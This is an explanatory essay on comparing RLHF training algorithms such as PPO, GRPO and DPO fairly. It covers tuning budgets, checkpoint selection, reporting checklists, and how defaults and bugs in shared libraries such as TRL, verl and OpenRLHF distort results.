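In the first competition, Distributed Shampoo won under the external tuning rule and Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rule. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* reports the latest self-tuning results, in which an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first among 13 entries. The runner-up was nominally a newer optimizer, but its settings made it effectively the same as AdamW, so a well-tuned version of the standard method beat 11 other entries.

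Even with fixed rules, the organisers' choices affect the ranking. One entry, Muon, came sixth but would have come first if every target had been 12% easier. It had narrowly missed several targets, and entries get no credit for a target they miss.

A comparison of RLHF methods could use the external tuning rule. People who know PPO well would set its hyperparameter ranges, including those for λ and the critic, and people who know DPO well would set the ranges for β and the learning rate. Each side would have to use the same ranges on several datasets, so it could not fit them to a single task. The rule would prevent a team that knows only one method from setting the ranges for both, though it would not make the two sides equally skilled.

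### Is being easy to tune a merit?

Ease of tuning is an advantage to anyone who has to pay for the tuning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* argues that large projects need methods that work without a hyperparameter search, because each extra run takes so much money, energy and time.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop ScaleRL, a recipe for training models on mathematics problems. For its loss they chose CISPO, the method that collapsed in Li's experiments, because it learns faster than DAPO's loss and is less sensitive to the upper clipping limit. CISPO performed about equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8, while changing the limit in DAPO's loss changed the performance the model could eventually reach. The researchers acknowledge that a carefully tuned DAPO loss might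 end up equally good.

A method can tolerate a wide range of settings and still fail at its recommended one. The clipping limits that GSPO's developers used, on the order of 0.0001, did not work well for Khatri and colleagues. At around 0.004, small changes to the limits hardly mattered. GSPO was then easy to tune but sometimes became unstable partway through training. On their largest model, restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not fix this.

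How easy an algorithm is to tune also depends on what people already know, such as the Zephyr team's settings for DPO or the fixes to PPO's λ and critic. A difficulty that one published recipe can remove is a weak argument against an algorithm. The difficulty is more lasting if the algorithm needs a new search for settings with every model, as may have happened with PPO when the Allen Institute moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1.

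Claims that a method is easy to tune need testing like any other claim. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) studied a method that learns from comparisons between attempts instead of numerical rewards. Yu set the criteria for the main claims before running the experiments and used 10 to 15 seeds. Among other negative results, Yu found that the method was not uniformly less sensitive to its settings.

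The easiest method to tune may not be the one with the best achievable score. In the safety experiment above, GRPO is much easier to tune, but its best score is hardly better.

### Choosing settings on separate data

Choosing settings on one set of prompts and measuring the final score on another guards against the winner's curse. Suppose two methods are equally good at every setting, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average, and the best of two about 0.6. If the researcher reports those scores, the method with 20 trials will appear 1.3 points better.

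A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tuning trials and uses separate prompts to choose the best trial and to report its score. If the same prompts serve both purposes, choosing the best trial inflates the reported score more for the method with noisier scores, even when both methods get the same number of trials.

In RLHF, the score used to choose settings matters too. Huang and colleagues' highest-reward summarisation runs produced some of the worst summaries. A search that picked the run with the highest training reward would have chosen one of those, and more trials would have made this more likely. It would be safer to choose settings using a judge that was not used in training.

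### When one run takes 100,000 GPU-hours

The largest ScaleRL run used 100,000 GPU-hours, so a search of 20 such runs would need two million. Khatri and colleagues instead tried to predict the result of a long run from its early part. They kept back 1,000 mathematics problems and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 training steps. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate $R$ as a function of compute $C$:

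$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the level at which the curve flattens out, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $s$ controls how steeply the curve rises. For the largest run on an 8-billion-parameter model, fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave an estimated $A$ of 0.645, and the second half of the run stayed close to the predicted curve. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the estimates of $A$ varied by up to 0.015, so the paper treats differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

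A setting that does best in short runs can do worse in long ones. The next table uses the curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted for two batch sizes and assumes that both runs start with a pass rate of 0.30.

| Compute | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GPU-hours | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 GPU-hours | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Eventual ceiling | 0.610 | 0.645 |

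A comparison at 4,000 GPU-hours would strongly favor the smaller batch, although the larger one eventually performs better. Fitting a curve to such a short run might not help much, because the larger batch has made only 15% of its eventual gain by then. Khatri and colleagues usually predicted the second half of a run from the first half, which saves much less compute than tuning on very small runs would.

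Shorter experiments did help the ScaleRL team choose the parts of their recipe. They tested most design choices for about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best. They then checked the combination in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, undoing one choice at a time. None of these variants clearly beat the full recipe, though most reached a similar performance ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it.

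Extrapolation also can't correct for a faulty implementation. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted to the less precise version could have predicted its performance perfectly and still have underestimated the algorithm.

The ScaleRL paper compared its recipe with four published ones, including one based on GRPO and one on DAPO, and ScaleRL had the highest performance ceiling. But ScaleRL's parts had been chosen through experiments on the same kind of model and problems, and the other recipes did not get an equally thorough search. The paper did adjust DAPO's clipping limit and give it a larger batch. The comparison did not include PPO.

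More recent work suggests caution about predicting ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The predictions held up well on mathematics and on average scores, but were less reliable on coding and planning.

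Cheng and colleagues also fitted a second curve, which has no ceiling and rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable, so the early results could not show whether a model would level off. After that, a model trained only on mathematics followed the second curve more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. They note that most training runs end long before the ceiling becomes visible.

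Optimizer rankings can also change with training length. Wen and colleagues found that Muon did best in shorter runs, but two other optimizers overtook it in longer ones. Short runs of PPO and GRPO can show which learns faster at that scale and rule out settings that fail early, but researchers still have to run at least the leading candidates for much longer to find out which produces the better model after long training.

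## What should a comparison report, and does shared code help?

Readers can check whether two methods got equal tuning only if the researchers describe how they tuned each one. Most reporting standards aim instead to let others repeat an experiment and get the same result, but a repeatable experiment can still be unfair. If researchers publish all the code and settings for a comparison against an untuned PPO, anyone can rerun it and find again that PPO does worse.

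### What existing standards require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a 16-question checklist. The questions include whether the paper gives the training settings and how the authors chose them, whether it has error bars, and how much compute the experiments took. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it. A copy of the instructions, *paper information checklist*, lists the compute needed for error bars as an acceptable reason. RLHF researchers can often give that reason honestly, because repeating a PPO run takes a lot of compute.

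The checklist has no separate question about baselines. Authors can truthfully answer that they described their settings even if they tried many for their own method and borrowed just one for the baseline. NeurIPS also asks reviewers whether the experiments support a paper's claims, so a reviewer who notices a weak baseline can object to it.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues make six recommendations:

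- publish the software environment so that others can run the same one
- repeat tests as small as AIME at least ten times, and give the mean and standard deviation
- choose the sampling temperature separately for each model, then keep it for every test
- leave enough room for long answers, and use the prompt format each model expects
- use an answer checker that recognises equivalent expressions
- release the code, prompts and outputs

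In their experiments, scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points when they tested the same model 20 times, and by up to 8% between computing clusters. But the recommendations are about testing finished models. Using ten seeds here means giving one trained model the same test ten times, which does not show how much the score would change if someone trained the model again.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for AI agents, which complete tasks over many steps using tools. Researchers would publish the rollouts (records of individual attempts) behind a score, the rule used to compute the score from them, and a list of what that rule left out. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes on ten others scores 60% if crashes count as failures and 67% if the program drops them. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories and found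 none that reported the number of failed or skipped attempts beside the score. When they rescored saved outputs under different rules, scores moved by up to 20.9 points. These records would show whether a rival method had crashed more often or faced a stricter grader, but not how many settings the researchers had tried for it.

### A short list for comparisons

Combining these standards with what went wrong in the RLHF comparisons gives six items that researchers should report for every method, not only their own.

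| Item | What to state | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Settings searched | the range tried for each setting, and the values of the rest | an important setting left alone, such as PPO's λ |
| Number of trials | all runs, including discarded ones, and their compute | a lead that comes from more attempts |
| Selection rule | the score and data used to choose settings and checkpoints | a choice that favours one method |
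| Seeds and intervals | the number of training runs and the spread of their scores | a lead due to chance |
| Software version | the libraries, their versions and any changes | a known bug |
| Published score | the rival's best result elsewhere, and how close the new run came | a missing component or an unknown bug |

Most of these take little space to report. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), a study of checking X-ray reports, names the versions of five software packages in one line. It also lists the seeds for its three runs and the parts of the program that used them, including the data loader, which was the part Li's seeds had not reached.

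*Budget Internalization* (2026) is a useful example of how to handle the rule for selecting checkpoints. It trained models under six conditions with three seeds each, and tested every run at both the checkpoint with the best validation score and the final step. The main finding held at both points in all 18 runs, so it can't depend on the selection rule.

Training with several seeds takes more compute. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters three times using almost the same recipe. Average scores on the main tests ranged from 20.2% to 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the standard deviation on a second set of tests was 1.0. The paper also tested one of the models twice to separate testing noise from training noise. With a standard deviation of 1 point, an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point lead requires about 17 training runs per method,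 and a two-point lead requires about six. Few researchers can do 17 runs, but reporting an interval would at least help readers see that a one-point lead between single runs means little. Small tests add to the problem. *What Broke &amp; Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes a ranking based on 36 examples that changed when the test grew to 500.

A paper can list all its settings without describing how the researchers searched for them. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives its GRPO settings in enough detail for another group to repeat the run, including the learning rate, group size, KL coefficient, batch sizes and library. But it gives only one value per setting, so readers can't tell whether the researchers tried any others. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) is more helpful because it explains that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when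 rewards were sparse, and that the researchers added one to make GRPO a stronger baseline.

### Signs of a neglected rival

Even when a paper leaves out most of these items, its results may contain clues that some algorithms were implemented with less effort than others. Each clue has at least one innocent explanation, so it justifies looking further but doesn't prove neglect.

| Sign | Example | Other possible cause |
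|---|---|---|
| The method scores below its own starting model | plain PPO solved 18.0% of APPS problems, its SFT model 38.6% | the training task differs from the test |
| Its responses become much shorter | Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO wrote 16.5 tokens per answer, other methods 39 to 62 | the reward favours short answers |
| Its best setting is at the edge of the search | 12 of 15 algorithms did best at Spangher and colleagues' lowest learning rate | lower values would make no difference |
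| Every seed gives exactly the same score | Li's DPO scored 51.18% three times | the test is very small |
| It scores well below published results | PPO won 67.6% of comparisons on Reddit summaries in one study and 77.6% in another | the judge or starting model differs |

For PPO, the critic deserves its own check. Researchers can measure how much of the variation in reward it predicts:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

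Here $R$ is the reward a response received and $V$ is the critic's prediction. If half the responses receive 1, half receive 0 and the critic predicts 0.5 for all of them, the explained variance is zero, and PPO is training a second network that a constant could replace. A negative value means the critic does worse than a constant. A high value is less informative, since Kazemnejad and colleagues' critic did well on this measure but could barely rank the steps of a solution.

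Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in its TRL library, suggests two more checks. The ratio between a token's new and old probability should stay near 1, and an average of 2 or 0.1 means the updates are too large. The reward after subtracting the KL penalty should keep rising. This check can catch a failed run, but a rising reward doesn't confirm that a run is good, because the responses can still get worse.

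### A 2026 claim that GRPO beats PPO

In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools for people who do not write in English. A model may choose the right tool but fill in a value in the wrong language, such as "tomorrow" when a Spanish speaker wrote "mañana". In a direct comparison, GRPO got the language right 81.2% of the time and PPO 72.6%. GRPO's calls were also fully correct more often, 66.9% of the time against 58.4%.

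| Item | What the paper discloses about PPO and GRPO |
|---|---|
| Settings searched | sampling settings and two extra weights for some tokens, but no learning rate, λ or critic settings |
| Number of trials | not given |
| Selection rule | the checkpoint with the most fully correct calls on validation data |
| Seeds and intervals | none |
| Software version | no training library named |
| Published score | no check against an earlier PPO or GRPO result |

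Chauhan and colleagues state that GRPO and PPO had identical training budgets, but do not say how they measured the budgets. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt and PPO sampled one, so if both trained on the same number of prompts, GRPO learned from eight times as many responses.

The paper also gives scores for the two methods in other places, and they differ from those in the direct comparison.

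| Part of the paper | GRPO: language | PPO: language | GRPO: full call | PPO: full call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 81.2 | 72.6 | 66.9 | 58.4 |
| Token-weight experiment, no extra weight | 74.0 | 71.1 | 55.3 | 45.4 |
| Stability analysis, no extra weight | 74.0 | 72.6 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| Fixed amount of training | 74.5 | 71.9 | 51.5 | 48.4 |

GRPO's lead on language is 8.6 points in the first row and 1.4 in the third, where PPO has more fully correct calls. Only GRPO's scores differ between those two rows, and the paper does not explain why. It has two test sets and does not specify which one the direct comparison used, so the rows may not be comparable.

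Chance could also have contributed to the 8.6-point lead. Chauhan and colleagues had 832 examples for training and testing combined. If 400 of them were in the test set, for instance, the lead would have a standard error of about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs.

The paper mainly studies SFT, and its results show how much the rule for selecting checkpoints can affect a comparison. After a fixed amount of training, GRPO made 51.5% of calls correctly and SFT made 40.4%. When Chauhan and colleagues took the best validation checkpoint for each, SFT rose to 67.4% and GRPO only to 55.3%. They published both results and concluded that SFT was a strong rival to reinforcement learning. They may have tuned PPO with the same care, but readers can't check that from the paper.

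### Shared libraries and their defaults

Researchers no longer have to write PPO themselves to compare a new method with it. TRL, OpenRLHF and verl are open-source libraries that include the main algorithms, and Open Instruct is the code the Allen Institute used to train *Tülu 3*. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends OpenRLHF to people who want to try a method without building all the infrastructure. A shared library supplies a working PPO, including details that the published formulas omit, and many people outside the research group can inspect the code.

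Many papers run the rival method with a shared library's default settings. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) follows most of verl's settings. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) takes GRPO from verl and runs two newer methods with their inventors' code and defaults. This is a reasonable way to avoid weakening a rival by accident, but nobody chose those defaults for the new task. If a library set λ to 0.95, for example, all its users would start with the value that made PPO collapse on long reasoning.

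The default version of an algorithm may also differ from the original. For example, the defaults listed in TRL's *GRPO Trainer* are far from the original GRPO, whose loss is given in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

| Setting | *DeepSeekMath* | TRL default |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 64 | 8 |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0 |
| Averaging of the loss | within each response, then across responses | over tokens, as in DAPO |

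TRL also stops each response at 256 tokens by default, which is too few for most long reasoning. A paper that reports beating "GRPO" in TRL may therefore have beaten something quite different from what DeepSeek published. Masters and colleagues count five versions of GRPO in one TRL configuration file, and note that TRL, OpenRLHF and verl differ in three defaults that DAPO's developers found important.

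Hugging Face's *Paper Index* provides separate settings for reproducing particular papers. For GRPO, it states that the original paper did not specify its settings, and substitutes those from *DeepSeek-R1*, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. But the original paper, *DeepSeekMath*, did specify a KL coefficient, and it was 40 times as large. A copy of the *Paper Index* also warns that TRL does not support dynamic sampling, one of DAPO's five main components. Leaving out dynamic sampling could help or hurt DAPO, since Lian got better results without it.

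According to verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the library leaves both of its KL penalties for PPO off by default. This default suits mathematics problems with checkable answers but is risky with a learned reward model.

The choice of library also affects how much tuning a team can do. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that verl processed 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens per second on each GPU as TRL. Masters and colleagues cite a test by OpenRLHF's developers in which one pass of GRPO over GSM8K took 1,657 seconds in OpenRLHF and 5,189 in TRL. If two methods get the same machine time in different libraries, one may get two or three times as many trials.

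### How one error reaches many papers

The DeepSpeed bug could affect SFT in TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, because all three can use DeepSpeed's optimizer. Limozin and colleagues cite seven papers on mixed methods that followed broadly the same SFT setup. Some researchers ran the faulty code and others copied the resulting scores, so several groups seemed to have confirmed independently that SFT was weak.

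An error in shared code distorts a comparison less when both methods run on that code. If Yan and colleagues had trained LUFFY with the same faulty optimizer as SFT, both scores would probably have dropped, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Shared code also lets one fix benefit many groups. A correction to DeepSpeed helps everyone who updates it, whereas a bug in a group's private code may last until the group stops using that code. If papers report version numbers, readers can work out which old results to doubt. Versions can matter even without a known bug. Masters and colleagues point to a report that OpenRLHF's reward curves diverged between two minor versions of vLLM, the program that generated the responses, even with the same seed. In another case, six users of verl found that it added an empty reasoning block to the training text, although the block was absent when the model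 generated its response.

If TRL and Unsloth, a faster alternative, are both installed, identical settings can train a model differently depending on which library loads first. This happens because Unsloth replaces parts of a package that TRL also uses. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) developed AlignTune, a toolkit that runs the same training job in either library and keeps the two apart to avoid this problem.

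### Reproducing a known result first

Before comparing a new method with PPO, researchers can check that their PPO works on a task with a good published result. Huang and colleagues did this by reproducing OpenAI's summarisation experiment. Hugging Face based TRL's PPO on their work and tested it with their one-billion-parameter SFT and reward models. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's. Hugging Face published the command, the trained model and the training logs. A researcher who runs the same command and gets a PPO model that scores close to 33% has a faulty installation.

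This test catches bugs and missing components, but not settings that fail on a different task. PPO with λ at 0.95 can pass because the summaries are only about 50 tokens long, but it can then collapse on responses of several thousand tokens. Researchers working on long reasoning need a known result with responses about as long as their own, such as the one in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*.

The known result also has to be good. For years, the published scores for matrix factorization on MovieLens came from badly configured runs, so matching them did not show that a setup was sound. The verl developers offer a reference run in which PPO raised a small Qwen model's score from 36.4 to 56.7, but they took the starting score from Qwen's blog, so part of the 20.3-point gain could come from a difference in evaluation. The 56.7 is still useful for checking an installation because the developers provide the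 command and logs.

### Do different libraries agree?

Libraries can agree closely on SFT once their code is correct. After Limozin and colleagues repaired OpenRLHF, its score was within 0.2 points of verl's. Before the repair, OpenRLHF's gradients during training were much smaller than verl's, so a researcher who compared the two could have spotted the problem without waiting for a final score. Limozin and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-check because neither bug produced an error message, and both appeared only when training was split into parts or spread over several GPUs.

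Two libraries can also agree because they share a mistake. OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl all averaged the SFT loss incorrectly, and comparing any two of them might not have revealed it. Masters and colleagues cite a similar finding of a bias related to response length in all the popular open-source versions of PPO. Anyone can catch such errors by working out the correct average by hand for one short and one long example with known losses, then comparing it with the program's.

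There is less evidence for reinforcement learning, where comparisons of libraries have tended to measure speed instead of final scores. Researchers who have to use two libraries can estimate the library's effect by running one method in both. Suppose PPO scores 50 in verl and GRPO scores 53 in TRL. If GRPO scores 51 in verl with the same settings, two of the three points probably come from the library.
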